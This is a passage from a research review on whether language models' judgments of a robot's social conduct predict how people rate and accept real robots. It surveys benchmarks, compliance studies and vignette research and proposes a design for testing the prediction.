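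Using pictures avoids the numbers, but models still have trouble with space. *RobotEQ* (Fang, Lian and colleagues, 2026) marked four regions or paths on pictures taken from a robot's point of view and asked which ones the robot could properly use. All the models did worse than people. Commercial models had a clear lead over open ones when judging acts in words, but not on this task.

In one picture, the robot had to find a path that would not disturb an event. GPT-5.5 chose a path that stayed well away from the guests but took the robot into the photographer's shot. A rule setting a minimum distance from people would not have caught this mistake.

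### When people see the scene but only read the act

The largest recent tests use material that falls between a written vignette and a video of a robot. In the main part of their study, Fang and colleagues showed annotators pictures of 2,035 scenes, most of them AI-generated, and had them label possible robot acts as proper or improper. The majority vote set the correct label for each of 3,171 acts. *RobotEQ-Video* (Che, Lian and colleagues, 2026) followed with more than 2,000 clips, mostly six to ten seconds long, and more than 16,000 acts.

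An annotator given the corridor scene in this format would see two people talking and read something like "drive between them". The annotator could tell how absorbed the two are in their conversation and how wide the corridor is. But no robot carries out the act, so its conduct, including its speed, its distance from the people and any apology, would be as open as in a vignette.

On the picture test, GPT-5.5 scored 73.9 and people scored 89.6 on macro-F1, which weights proper and improper acts equally and reaches 100 when every label is right. On the video test, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked first among 48 models, averaging 79.5 over four measures, while people averaged 86.9. The video test did not include GPT-6 Astra, so the best current model may do better.

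People probably have an advantage whenever the majority vote is the standard, because their own votes helped form it. One of the four measures instead counts how often a model's judgments match those of each individual annotator. On real recordings, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 78.1% on this measure and people scored 83.1%, a gap of five points. The gap on macro-F1 for the same recordings was nearly 12 points.

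Che and colleagues also dropped acts on which the annotators did not clearly agree. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes many of the borderline cases in which the robot's manner would probably determine people's judgments. If half the annotators would let the robot through and half would not, a slow approach could persuade those who would not. Good results on the remaining acts don't show that a model can predict judgments in such cases. To avoid cultural mismatches, the team used Chinese annotators and videos of Chinese people. All eight annotators were also students familiar with robots of this kind.

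To test how much people relied on what they saw, Fang and colleagues removed the picture, and Che and colleagues replaced the video with a single frame. Annotators' scores fell in both cases, which is evidence that people learn something from a moving scene about which acts are proper. It is weaker evidence against vignettes, because in the conditions without any picture people read only the proposed act, with no description of the scene. Fang and colleagues had also removed acts that people could judge without the picture, so scores were bound to drop somewhat.

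Che and colleagues also tried showing models the act. For 400 clips, a video generator produced a continuation from the last frame and the proposed act, and a model then judged the act from the clip and the continuation. The extra video helped. However, the generator invents how the robot carries out the act, much as a reader does, and the robot it shows may brake more smoothly than the one a team has bought. A team could use the same procedure with a simulation or test footage of its own robot.

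In the newer video test, most open models did better in their reasoning versions. Qwen3.5-27B rose from 71.8 to 77.1, although Qwen3-VL-30B fell from 76.0 to 74.4. In 2024, by contrast, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before answering lowered its average correlation with the video raters by 0.15, and Wachowiak and colleagues suggested that social ratings draw more on intuition than on logic. A team should therefore test a model with the same reasoning settings that the robot will use.

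### When software does the scoring

In the automatic scoring used by Zhao and colleagues, the designers, not observers, decided which norm applied to each scene. For four of the eleven types of task, GPT-4o-mini scored the parts that depended on the wording of the model's plan. A person who applied the same criteria agreed with the automatic score on 238 of 240 sampled outputs. This shows that the software applies the criteria correctly, but a bystander might use different criteria.

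In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let models control a robot in a simulated household where its actions have consequences. The models chose commands such as speaking, moving to a person or picking up an object. The 750 scored episodes test, among other things, whether the robot keeps a secret or recognizes that a conversation is over. In one episode, a small child mistakes a cup of wine for juice. The robot has to move the cup, because she can reach it even if the robot refuses to give it to her.

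GPT-6 Astra passed 83.5% of the episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 82.0%. GPT-4o passed 24.3%, although it had correctly answered 98.75% of Chowdhury and colleagues' questions about written stories. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the results show that a model can answer questions about norms almost perfectly and still do badly when it has to act.

Some of GPT-4o's failures had little to do with social judgment. It often wrote a reply without issuing the command to say it, so the residents heard nothing. People would probably think a silent robot rude, even if the model had written a good reply. The software around a model can make a large difference. In three of the six sets of episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 46.2% of the time with a minimal interface and 79.5% of the time with better tools, a memory system and fuller instructions. An agreement score describes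 only the model, but people interact with the model and this software together.

The residents were also software. A language model chose their reactions, mostly from a prepared list, and checks inside the simulator scored most episodes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored the 273 episodes that needed a judgment about language. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on about 90% of the sampled items, roughly as well as the annotators agreed with one another. But the annotators were checking items on a scoring sheet, such as whether the robot had given away a surprise, not saying whether they would want the robot at home.

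Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator leaves out motor control and real-time interaction, which limits what it can test about fine timing. They also designed each episode to have one appropriate outcome, so two robots that reached it, one gently and the other with a lurch, would presumably get the same score.

| Study | What the model received | What people saw | Who or what set the standard |
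|---|---|---|---|
| Wachowiak and colleagues | Descriptions, or frames and dialogue | Videos of a robot acting | 186 viewers |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Stories or comic strips about people | The same stories and strips | Two of the researchers |
| Bu and colleagues | Clips from a robot's camera | Recordings of people near a robot that a researcher steered | One expert operator |
| Fang and colleagues | A picture and a written act | The same picture and act | Majority of annotators |
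| Che and colleagues | A video and a written act | The same video and act | Majority of annotators |
| Zhao and colleagues | Simulated images and a goal | Sampled outputs, as a check | Designers' rules, and GPT-4o-mini for some tasks |
| Kim and colleagues | Simulated views and speech | Sampled scoring items, as a check | Simulator checks and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |

Of these seven studies, only the one by Wachowiak and colleagues used ratings from a larger group of people who had watched a robot act. No language model chose that robot's actions.

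### People who talked to a robot with a language model behind it

The most direct ratings of a robot that acts on a language model's choices come from the people who dealt with it. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* uses ratings from two such groups. In the first, 25 older adults each talked in Swedish to a Furhat robot for about seven minutes, while ChatGPT supplied the robot's words. Afterwards, they rated how satisfying, enjoyable, interesting and strange the conversation had been.

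Five models later read translated transcripts and estimated each person's ratings. Their correlations with the actual ratings varied by question and model:

| What the person rated | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Interest | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Satisfaction | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Comfort (strangeness reversed) | −0.67 | −0.44 |

With 25 people, even the best value has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.45 to 0.87. All five models also overestimated satisfaction, interest and comfort, which fits GPT-4's generous ratings of the robot videos.

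The negative correlations for comfort are the most surprising result. The paper attributes them to models treating engagement as comfort, so that someone who talks a lot appears to be at ease. That is possible, since a person can be fascinated by a robot and find it strange at the same time. But a questionnaire item scored the wrong way round would produce the same pattern, so it would be worth checking the coding before relying on the result. In a further test with invented conversations ranging from happy to hostile, the models' strangeness ratings ran exactly opposite to their other ratings. The paper counts this as the same failure, although one would expect a happy conversation to seem less strange than a hostile one.

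Three experts also rated the overall quality of the 25 conversations. The models' correlations with the experts were slightly negative, from −0.21 to −0.33, and none was significant. The same models agreed moderately with the participants about enjoyment but showed no agreement with outside judges about quality. The participants and experts answered different questions as well as judging from different positions, but the contrast is still a reason to ask whose judgments a "human standard" refers to.

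These correlations compare people rather than acts. A correlation of 0.72 means that a model could predict fairly well who had enjoyed talking to the robot, but it doesn't show whether the model could predict which of two replies a person would prefer. A robot needs that second kind of prediction to choose what to say.

In the second group, four members of a laboratory talked to a NAO robot that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its replies. At every turn, the model rated the conversation from the transcript and camera images while the person rated it separately (one person asked the researchers not to use the camera). After the conversation, the people and the model both rated enjoyment 4.5 out of 5 on average, but the people rated strangeness 3.5 on average and the model rated it 1.25. A sample of four laboratory members can't show how common this gap is. If it is common, a robot that monitors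 its conversations this way would often fail to detect that someone finds it strange, and so would have no reason to change its manner.

Neither group reports how well the model agrees with people who only read about the same acts. Measuring this would require other people to read the robot's replies and rate them on the same questions. The model's agreement with these readers could then be compared with its agreement with participants. Other user studies might allow this comparison. Bu and colleagues cite early evidence that a robot with a language model did about as well in brainstorming as one with a hidden human operator. The 86 studies that Wang, Xu and colleagues reviewed probably include more participant ratings. A team that kept a record of what its robot did could have new readers rate those acts for the price of an online survey.

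Such records have a drawback, because they contain only the acts that the model chose. Suppose a model's ratings correlate at 0.82 with observers' ratings over all the acts a robot might consider, but the acts it carries out are only half as spread out in the model's ratings. If *r* is the correlation over all acts and *u* is the spread that remains, as a share of the original, the correlation among the acts that people actually see is

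r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²),

provided that the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it. With *r* = 0.82 and *u* = 0.5, it falls to 0.58. A low correlation among the acts a robot performed is therefore compatible with a model that is good at ruling out bad ones, and only ratings of acts that the model rejected could confirm that it is.

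## From approving ratings to acceptance in practice

Even a perfect prediction of how observers will rate a robot would not establish link 3, the step from ratings to acceptance in practice. Researchers use "acceptance" for several different measurements, and a robot can do well on one and badly on another.

### Four meanings of acceptance

Suppose the fast robot from the corridor case starts making deliveries on an office floor. Researchers could measure its acceptance in at least four ways, and each measure could be high for reasons other than approval.

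| Meaning | What researchers record in the corridor | What could raise it without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of appropriateness | How acceptable the two speakers find the way the robot passed | Politeness towards the researchers |
| Stated intention | Whether they say they would use the robot or do what it asks | Curiosity, or a wish to seem helpful |
| Behavior during the encounter | Whether they step aside, comply with a request or keep their distance | Fear of a collision, urgency, apparent authority |
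| Continued tolerance | Whether they still share the corridor with the robot after some weeks, without complaining | No other route, or nobody to complain to |

The two speakers might rate the fast robot 2 out of 7, say they don't want it on their floor, and still jump aside every time it comes. The slow robot gives people time to finish their sentence and stay where they are, so a team that counted only how often people make room could conclude that the fast robot is more welcome.

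### Doing what a robot asks

In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues, 2011), people moved books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. They readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both cases, but they were more likely to fulfil an unusual request, and gave the robot more personal space, when it was in the room. The difference remained when the researchers added three-dimensional information to make the gestures on the video clearer, so misread gestures probably don't explain it.

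People also described the interaction more positively when the robot was in the room. Compliance and approval rose together, but this doesn't show that people complied because they approved. They might have found it awkward to refuse with the robot standing there, or assumed that the researchers wanted them to go along. *The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, also found that robots were more persuasive and better liked in the room than on a screen. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) mentions the greater compliance with physical robots when discussing informed consent. If people comply just because a robot is present, their compliance is poor evidence that they agree.

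The distance people keep from a robot is just as hard to interpret, because they may leave room out of respect or fear. Lehmann, Rojik and Hoffmann (2020), in *Should a small robot have a small personal space?*, had 40 people walk up to a NAO robot placed at about their eye level. The participants stopped 48 centimetres away on average. Some called the robot unfriendly when it leaned back from them, but the leaning hardly changed how close people stood, so measuring only the distance would have missed this complaint.

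People's opinions can be even harder to see in an emergency. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot they had reason to doubt. According to Georgia Tech's account, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

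The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had entered through. All of them followed it, however badly it had performed earlier. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Someone who knew only the simulation results would probably have predicted that the volunteers would not follow a robot that had performed badly.

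Everybody followed the robot, so their behavior can't correlate with their opinions of it or show whether those who had seen it fail thought less of it. The volunteers questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

Answers about an imagined fire vary more. Robinette and colleagues asked people afterwards whether following the robot meant that they trusted it. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, point out that this question may have suggested the answer, and they instead asked why people would comply. Their 46 participants watched videos of two robots, the box-shaped TurtleBot and the partly humanlike TIAGo. The robots told them to follow the robot to an assembly point during a fire alarm, hand over some identification, or unplug another robot's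 internet cable.

| Would comply with the instruction to | TurtleBot | TIAGo |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the robot in a fire | 79% | 93% |
| Hand over identification | 38% | 25% |
| Unplug the cable | 88% | 66% |

These figures, which the paper calls compliance, are stated intentions. The percentages fit groups of 14 to 16 people, so the gaps between the two robots amount to about two to four answers each and may well be due to chance. The difference between the fire and the identification request is too large to be chance. Participants who said they would not follow the robot in a fire doubted that it could lead them to the assembly point. Some of the Georgia Tech volunteers had much better reason to doubt their robot's guidance but followed it anyway.

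Some people said they would obey TIAGo because its broad shoulders reminded them of a policeman or a guide, and others said they would obey the TurtleBot because it looked cute. Neither reason has much to do with whether the request was appropriate.

People may even comply after saying they don't want to. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* reports experiments in which about half the participants kept doing a tedious task under a robot's direction after saying they wanted to stop. According to Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It*, the task included changing the file extensions of hundreds and then thousands of images, and participants were free to quit at any time. 46% kept working for a knee-high humanoid robot, compared with 86% for a man in a lab coat.

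A simple rule helps to sort these cases. Let *a* be how much a person approves of a request, *p* the pressure to go along with it, and *c* what it costs to comply. The person complies if

a + p > c.

When *p* is much larger than *c*, as in a smoke-filled hallway, nearly everyone complies, so we learn almost nothing about *a* from their compliance. Compliance is better evidence of approval when people can simply walk on, because *p* is then small. In the corridor, *p* includes the risk of the robot hitting someone's shins, so stepping aside is one of the least informative behaviors to count. The rule is only a sketch, but it gives a team a reason to ask how easily people could have refused before treating compliance as acceptance.

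### Hypothetical answers and real choices

Outside robotics, researchers have compared what people say about a described case with what they do in a real one. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) uses votes on Swiss citizenship as the real case. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on individual applicants. Voters received a leaflet that described each applicant briefly, as a vignette would, including age, education, language skills and country of origin. They then voted by secret ballot on whether to grant that person citizenship.

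In 2014, the researchers asked 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities to decide on ten or more invented applicants. Some citizens saw one applicant at a time and others saw two, described in either a short text or a table. One group had to choose between two applicants. The researchers then estimated how much each characteristic changed the chance of rejection and compared 21 of these effects with those in the real votes.

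| How respondents saw the applicants | Average error in the effects | Correlation with real shares of "no" votes | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two side by side in a table | 2 points | 0.44 | 56% |
| Two short texts | 3 points | 0.29 | 63% |
| One in a table | 5 points | 0.29 | 70% |
| One short text | 4 points | 0.26 | 72% |
| Two in a table, forced choice | 4 points | 0.34 | Not possible |
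| Same forced choice, mostly students | 7 points | 0.13 | Not possible |

The errors are in percentage points. The side-by-side table did well, given that even the effects estimated from the real votes reached a correlation of only 0.58. The characteristics on a leaflet can't explain everything about a result.

In the real votes, origin mattered most. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The side-by-side table reproduced this gap almost exactly. The single short text looked most like the real leaflet, but none of its origin effects differed significantly from zero.

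Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that people took the task less seriously when they saw one applicant at a time. Respondents who saw two at once spent about 60% more time on their decisions, and fewer of them accepted everybody. Respondents who accept everybody pull every estimated effect towards zero. Robot vignettes raise the same concern, since people often judge one act at a time and may click "acceptable" for all of them.

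The survey was also much too lenient. Applied to the actual applicants, the results from the side-by-side table predicted that 21% would be rejected, but 37% were. A survey can therefore identify fairly well why people reject applicants and still underestimate how often they do. As with Model A's generous ratings, the leniency is mainly a problem for a robot that blocks acts below a fixed cut-off.

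*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) reports a less encouraging result from a choice that appeared to have consequences. Students first judged ten written dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. One or two weeks later, 192 of them entered a laboratory with two cages attached to an electroshock machine. In 20 seconds, five mice would apparently get a painful shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in the other cage. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students only read about the mice and said what they would do.

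Of the students who read about the mice, 34% said they would not press the button. Of those who faced the choice in the laboratory, only 16% did not press it. Approval of sacrifice in the written dilemmas predicted the imagined choice, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (a value of 1 means no association). For the choice in the laboratory, the odds ratio was 1.35 and not significant (p = 0.41).

Despite these numbers, the written dilemmas could still be useful for predicting behavior. Bostyn and colleagues did not test whether the two odds ratios differed from each other, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives p = 0.36 for the difference. By the same calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the laboratory choice's odds ratio is about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14.

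Bialek (2019), a critical comment on the study, rejects the view that hypothetical dilemmas reveal little about real decisions. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) calculate that the laboratory sample had at least a 97% chance of detecting an association as strong as the one for imagined mice. The wide interval suggests more uncertainty than this figure does. The experiment makes a strong association less likely, but a moderate one remains possible.

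Some of the students also did not believe the shocks would be delivered. On average, they were about 55% sure that no shock would come, though only 12 were completely certain. Most still felt very uncomfortable. Those who had approved of sacrifice in the written dilemmas reported less discomfort and less doubt about their decision in the laboratory. Ratings of a robot might likewise predict how people feel in an encounter better than they predict how people act.

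The results probably differ mainly because the two studies tried to predict different things. Hainmueller and colleagues predicted which applicants a population would reject, while Bostyn and colleagues predicted which individuals would press a button. We can learn from people's answers which cases most of them object to without learning who will act on an objection. A robot choosing between acts needs to predict what most people will object to, which is the kind of prediction that worked in Switzerland.

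The robot case is closer to the mouse study, though, in how much the medium changes. The Swiss voters read a description before a real vote, and the survey respondents read nearly the same information, so the medium hardly changed. The students read about people and then stood in front of live animals, with a timer running and an experimenter in the background. Someone who reads about a robot and later meets it in a corridor goes through a similar change.

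Experience may also matter. The Swiss analysis included only people who said they had voted in such referendums, whereas few students are likely to have ever had to decide which mouse to shock. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may use hypothetical answers to look virtuous, and that inexperience may distort their idea of what they would do. Inexperience could easily affect judgments of robots too, because many people have never dealt with one.

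The size of the sample did not make up for surveying the wrong people. In the Swiss follow-up with students and university staff, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia received no penalty. A hospital that wants to know how patients will react to a robot shouldn't assume that engineering students' answers will match those of patients.

In both studies, the overall rates differed between real and hypothetical choices. Swiss voters rejected applicants at a rate 16 points higher than the survey predicted, and students who faced the real choice about the mice were 18 points more likely to redirect the shock than those who imagined it. Bostyn and colleagues also describe an experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues in which people were more willing to harm others for money in reality than hypothetically. These differences cannot be used to correct forecasts about robots, because the choices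 have too little in common. But they give a reason to doubt any forecast, such as "80% of visitors will let the robot through", that comes only from a questionnaire.

### People who never agreed to meet a robot

Unlike participants in a laboratory study, workers whose office a robot enters and pedestrians who have to share the pavement with a delivery robot usually haven't agreed to the encounter. For *In the Wild HRI Scenario*, researchers sent a TIAGo robot to people in their offices without telling them beforehand. Thirteen people refused to interact with it, for quite different reasons.

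One person put his headphones back on and ignored the robot. Two looked at it while it talked but did nothing else. Two others wanted to interact but had to leave for work. A busy woman went to the researchers' office to ask whether she had to take part, which suggests that people may sometimes go along with a robot because they think they must. In one office, the occupants were very angry to find the robot in their doorway. A count of refusals alone would not have distinguished the angry people from those who were merely busy.

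Robots that collect rubbish have also drawn mixed reactions. In Yang (2015), a team steered a rubbish barrel up to people during eight lunchtime sessions in two crowded campus dining places and saw clear positive and negative responses. Discover's *Even Trash Can Robots Need Social Skills* reports that in a Stanford cafeteria, some people pointedly ignored such a robot and one kicked it to move it along. The kick is easy to interpret, but ignoring the robot is as ambiguous here as in the café study by Bu and colleagues.

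People's reactions can change even when the robot does nothing. *Robots as addressable non-persons* analyses an encounter between museum visitors and Nadine, a humanlike robot. A man was looking at the robot when his companion, a woman, came to stand close beside him. The two then looked at the sign on the robot's desk and the information board behind it, and treated Nadine as an exhibit rather than someone they might talk to. Having company can therefore affect how a person responds to a robot, and a vignette with only one human character leaves this out.

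Field studies can also overstate acceptance by counting only the people who stop. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a robot or a human offered people gifts. Overall, people were no more willing to accept the offer from the robot than from the human, but substantially more of them ignored the robot.

An acceptance rate can depend heavily on whether it counts everyone who passed or only those who stopped. In an invented example, 100 people pass a robot and 100 pass a human. Forty stop for the robot and 20 of them accept its offer, while 80 stop for the human and 40 of them accept. The acceptance rate among those who stopped is 50% in both cases, but among everyone who passed it is 20% for the robot and 40% for the human. The 20% rate takes into account the people who ignored the robot, but it doesn't show that they disliked it.

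### After the first meeting

Ratings from a first encounter with a robot may partly reflect novelty. Some people in the gift study were visibly excited that a robot was talking to them, which may have made them more willing to accept, while others were apprehensive. Both reactions could fade as people get used to seeing the robot in the building, so ratings might rise or fall.

Reliability probably becomes more important over time. *Guide robots' acceptance in organizations* draws on interviews with users, managers and distributors of robots that show people around. Interviewees reported that users quickly lost confidence when the robots disconnected, froze or failed to navigate. They also complained that robots got stuck or took inefficient routes, and some had seen colleagues or visitors hesitate to touch the robot. These are recollections rather than repeated measurements, so they can't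 show how much confidence people lost or how quickly.

A study with one encounter per person would miss the problem because most participants would never see the robot fail. Suppose that a robot blocks the corridor on 5% of its trips and passes smoothly on the rest. If observers rate a smooth pass 5 out of 7 and a blocked corridor 1, the average is 4.8, which looks fine. But someone who works on that floor and meets the robot four times a day has 80 encounters in four working weeks. On average, the robot will block her way four times in that period. If the failures are independent, the chance that it blocks her at least once is 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or about 98%.

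Familiarity could also make people more accepting of the robot. The two speakers may at first step back in a hurry because they don't know whether it will stop. After a week they may have learned that it always does, and move aside calmly. It will still interrupt their conversation, though, and the tenth interruption may annoy them more than the first. People may get used to conduct that is strange but harmless and become less patient with small intrusions that keep taking up their time. If so, first ratings would underestimate later acceptance of a robot that turns its head oddly and overestimate it for one that regularly cuts through conversations.

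Later ratings have a different problem, because people who dislike the robot may no longer be there to rate it. Suppose ten colleagues use the corridor. Six rate the robot 5 and four rate it 2, so the average is 3.8. If those four start taking another route, the average among those who remain rises to 5.0 and complaints may stop, although nobody likes the robot more than before.

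## How to design a study that tests the prediction

To test whether a model's judgments predict how people judge a real robot, a team needs ratings of the same acts from the model, from people who read about the acts, and from people who see or meet the robot. Wang and colleagues counted 58 laboratory experiments and 17 field deployments among the 86 studies of robots with language models, and a team running one of these could add a group of readers with little extra work. A team that adjusts its prompt after seeing people's ratings can no longer use those ratings to test the new prompt.

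### Choosing the acts and filming them

The robot's own log is the easiest source of acts, but it leaves out every act the model rejected. Published lists of norms cover more, though they may have been in the model's training data, sometimes with people's ratings attached. Researchers can also build a list by combining features and draw acts from it at random. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, recommend treating the scenarios in an experiment as a sample, just as researchers treat its participants. A random draw from a defined list supports a claim about the whole list.

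For an office robot, a team might combine six errands, five things people nearby could be doing and four ways the robot could respond (go through, go round, wait or ask). That gives 120 acts, minus any that make no sense. A random draw could contain few bad acts, so colleagues first sort the list into acts people will probably approve of, acts they will probably dislike and doubtful ones. The team then draws eight from each group. The doubtful acts are the most useful, because a robot that has ruled out the acts people would probably dislike still has to choose among the doubtful ones.

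Each act needs several executions. *ELEGNT* (2025) filmed six scenarios twice, once with only the movements the task required and once with added expressive movements, such as showing curiosity about what the user was doing. Pairs like these can test whether expressive movement helps, but a team that wants to know how people will judge its own robot should film what that robot does at its normal settings, including its clumsier moments. Three executions of 24 acts make 72 clips, which can be short. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) used 78 clips of about ten seconds and showed each participant ten of them.

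Each rater should see only one execution of any act, since someone who sees all three will notice the differences and may exaggerate them. A rotation such as a Latin square can spread the executions evenly across raters. *Designing for Difference* (2025) used a Latin square to pair filmed robot behaviors, including an antisocial one, with four kinds of human partner.

### Three texts for each clip

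The team then writes three texts about each clip. For the fast robot in the corridor, they might look like this (the details are invented):

| Text | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare action | A robot passes between two people who are talking, and they step back to make room. |
| Action with measurements | Two people are talking, 1.2 metres apart. A robot half a metre wide drives towards the gap at 1.2 metres per second and doesn't slow down. They step back when it is a metre away, and it passes 30 centimetres from the nearer one without speaking. |
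| Narration | The robot came down the corridor quite fast, and I kept expecting it to brake. The woman was in the middle of a sentence. They both jerked back at the last moment, and it shot through the gap. |

A filter would receive the bare action, which is the same for all three executions. The robot's sensors could supply most of the measurements. The narration conveys the robot's manner best, but it relies on a person having already perceived that manner.

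Axelsson, Reimann and colleagues (2025) give useful advice on narration in *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!*. They recommend writing up failed encounters as short first-person accounts, starting with too much detail and cutting it later, perhaps after a few hours' break. In one of their examples, an elderly person in a rest home told a robot about a holiday. The robot talked for about ten seconds and ended with a question. The person said "Huh?" and changed the subject. Summarizing this as "The robot asks a follow-up question" would leave out all of these details.

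Axelsson and colleagues wrote about robots they had worked on, and they point out that the author's perspective always shapes such an account. In a test, the narrator should be someone who did not build the robot and does not know the hypothesis. The narrator also should not have watched another version of the same act, because someone who has just seen the slow robot will naturally mention the fast one's speed. Having two narrators describe each clip will show how much depends on who writes the description.

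Narrators should leave out verdicts such as "rude", which would give the model the answer. Whether to allow a phrase like "shot through" is harder to decide, because it describes the robot's speed but also implies disapproval. A second person can mark such phrases so that the team can check whether the model does well only on descriptions that contain them.

Both people and the model should rate all three texts. If people who read the measurements give ratings close to those of people who watched the clip, but the model doesn't, the model is poor at turning measurements into an impression. If people, like the model, come close only with the narration, the measurements convey too little. If the model does well only on narrations, a robot can't benefit from it until another program can write them.

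### Fixing the predictions before anyone rates

A model can give quite different answers depending on how a team sets it up. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) compared 85 people's answers on two psychological scales with 252 sets of simulated answers. The sets differed in the model, its settings, the personal details in the prompt and whether the model received the questions together or separately. Sets that did well on one criterion, such as ranking the participants correctly, often did badly on another.

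Cummins also tried 66 alternative set-ups for a published study of simulated survey answers. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. If a team tried all 66 and reported the best, the 0.84 would be a real result but a poor guide to how well the model would do next time.

Before collecting ratings, the team should therefore write down:

- the exact version of the model, and its temperature (which controls how random its answers are) or reasoning setting
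- the full prompt, including any description of the person whose rating the model should predict
- whether the model gives its own rating or estimates people's average
- whether it sees one act at a time, how often it answers, and how the team combines or rescales the answers.

The researchers should then run the model on every text and post its answers, with a date, in a public registry. If the model will also judge the clips, they should post those answers there too.

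A team that wants to improve its prompt can draw extra acts to tune it on. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that split its scenarios this way, using one part to find the best prompts and the other to measure accuracy. All executions of an act have to stay in the same part, or the test will include acts already used for tuning.

The split also helps if some of the acts were in the model's training data. Passing between two speakers, for example, appears in published robot research. If researchers draw the acts at random from a fixed list and keep the test acts separate, the accuracy estimate is valid for that list even if the model has memorised some of it, but it may be too high for new acts. Researchers rarely check this. A review that Hullman and colleagues cite found that only one of 53 studies compared models with people on new scenarios.

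A few pairs of sentences that differ slightly in wording but greatly in meaning make a good additional test. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made such changes in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* and found notable differences between models' and people's responses. According to Cummins's summary, people adjusted their ratings while the models gave nearly the same ones. For the corridor scenario, the pair could be "goes through after they have stepped back" and "goes through before they have stepped back".

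### Can the model stand in for the readers?

Robot sessions are expensive, but saving money by simulating the people who read the scenarios may produce inaccurate judgments. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people in a test of software that learns a person's writing preferences. They found hints of bias and a lack of depth in the model's text and judgments, which kept it from simulating people accurately.

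Hullman and colleagues object more generally that a model's errors can be small on average and still distort a comparison if they vary with whatever the researcher is studying. Suppose a model rates slow executions half a point too low and fast ones half a point too high. Its level offset is zero, but it shrinks the difference between slow and fast by a full point. In a simulation they cite, when labels were 90% accurate, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

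They therefore accept simulated answers as evidence only after a correction based on real ones. In its simplest form, for an average rating, the correction is

corrected average = model's average over all acts − average of (model − people) over a random sample of acts that people also rated.

If the model averages 4.6 over all 120 acts, and on the sampled acts it averages 4.5 while people average 3.9, the corrected average is 4.6 − 0.6 = 4.0. If the team sampled equal numbers of acts from groups of different sizes, it has to weight the groups first. This corrects the overall average but doesn't show whether the model is right about any particular act. The saving in participants can also be small. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human decisions gave at most about as much information as 11,275 human decisions would have.

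Using simulated participants to try out the questions is less risky. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses the reasoning that models produce when answering as participants to check whether different groups would understand a question in the same way. This could reveal that "appropriate" might mean safe, polite or allowed. But Hullman and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its answer, so a few people should try the questions too.

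### Assigning people to text, video or presence

Researchers should recruit readers, viewers and people who meet the robot from one pool and randomly assign them to a medium. Teams often recruit online for text and video and locally for the robot, as Tsoi and colleagues did, and then can't tell whether differences in ratings come from the medium or the people. Tsoi and colleagues suggest repeating their study with everyone on site. A cheaper solution is to have a small group of local people read the texts too. If their ratings match those of online readers, the difference in recruitment is less of a worry.

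The alternative is to show the same people every medium, which takes fewer participants but lets one experience affect the next. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025), ten people rated seven versions of a robot arm's movement in person and on video. Changes in timing affected how humanlike, lively and intelligent the arm seemed in person, but on video the effects were weaker and not significant on any of the three scales. Video may well make differences between the movements less noticeable. But if the live session came first, as the description suggests, having already seen the movements could also have weakened people's reactions. It is safer to show each person many acts in a single medium.

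A real robot never performs an act exactly the same way twice. Tsoi and colleagues showed each viewer the recording of one live participant's session, so a difference between the viewer's and the participant's judgments can't come from variation in the robot's performance. The team can base the measurements and the narration on the same recording, so all the ratings are about one event. It should plan some spare sessions, since Tsoi and colleagues lost 35 of their 213 recruits to incomplete recordings or surveys.

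Any introduction to the robot must also be the same in every medium. Rueben, Bernieri and colleagues (2017), in *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot*, showed 64 people a 16-second animation of a robot opening a fridge and looking inside. Some had read that their sister was steering the robot, and others had read that it was a home appraiser they had never met in person. The first group was more comfortable by 0.85 standard deviations, although the robot did the same thing in both cases. If people who read about the corridor robot learn that it is delivering medicine and people who see it in the corridor don't, the team could easily mistake the effect of that information for an effect of the medium.

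### What to measure

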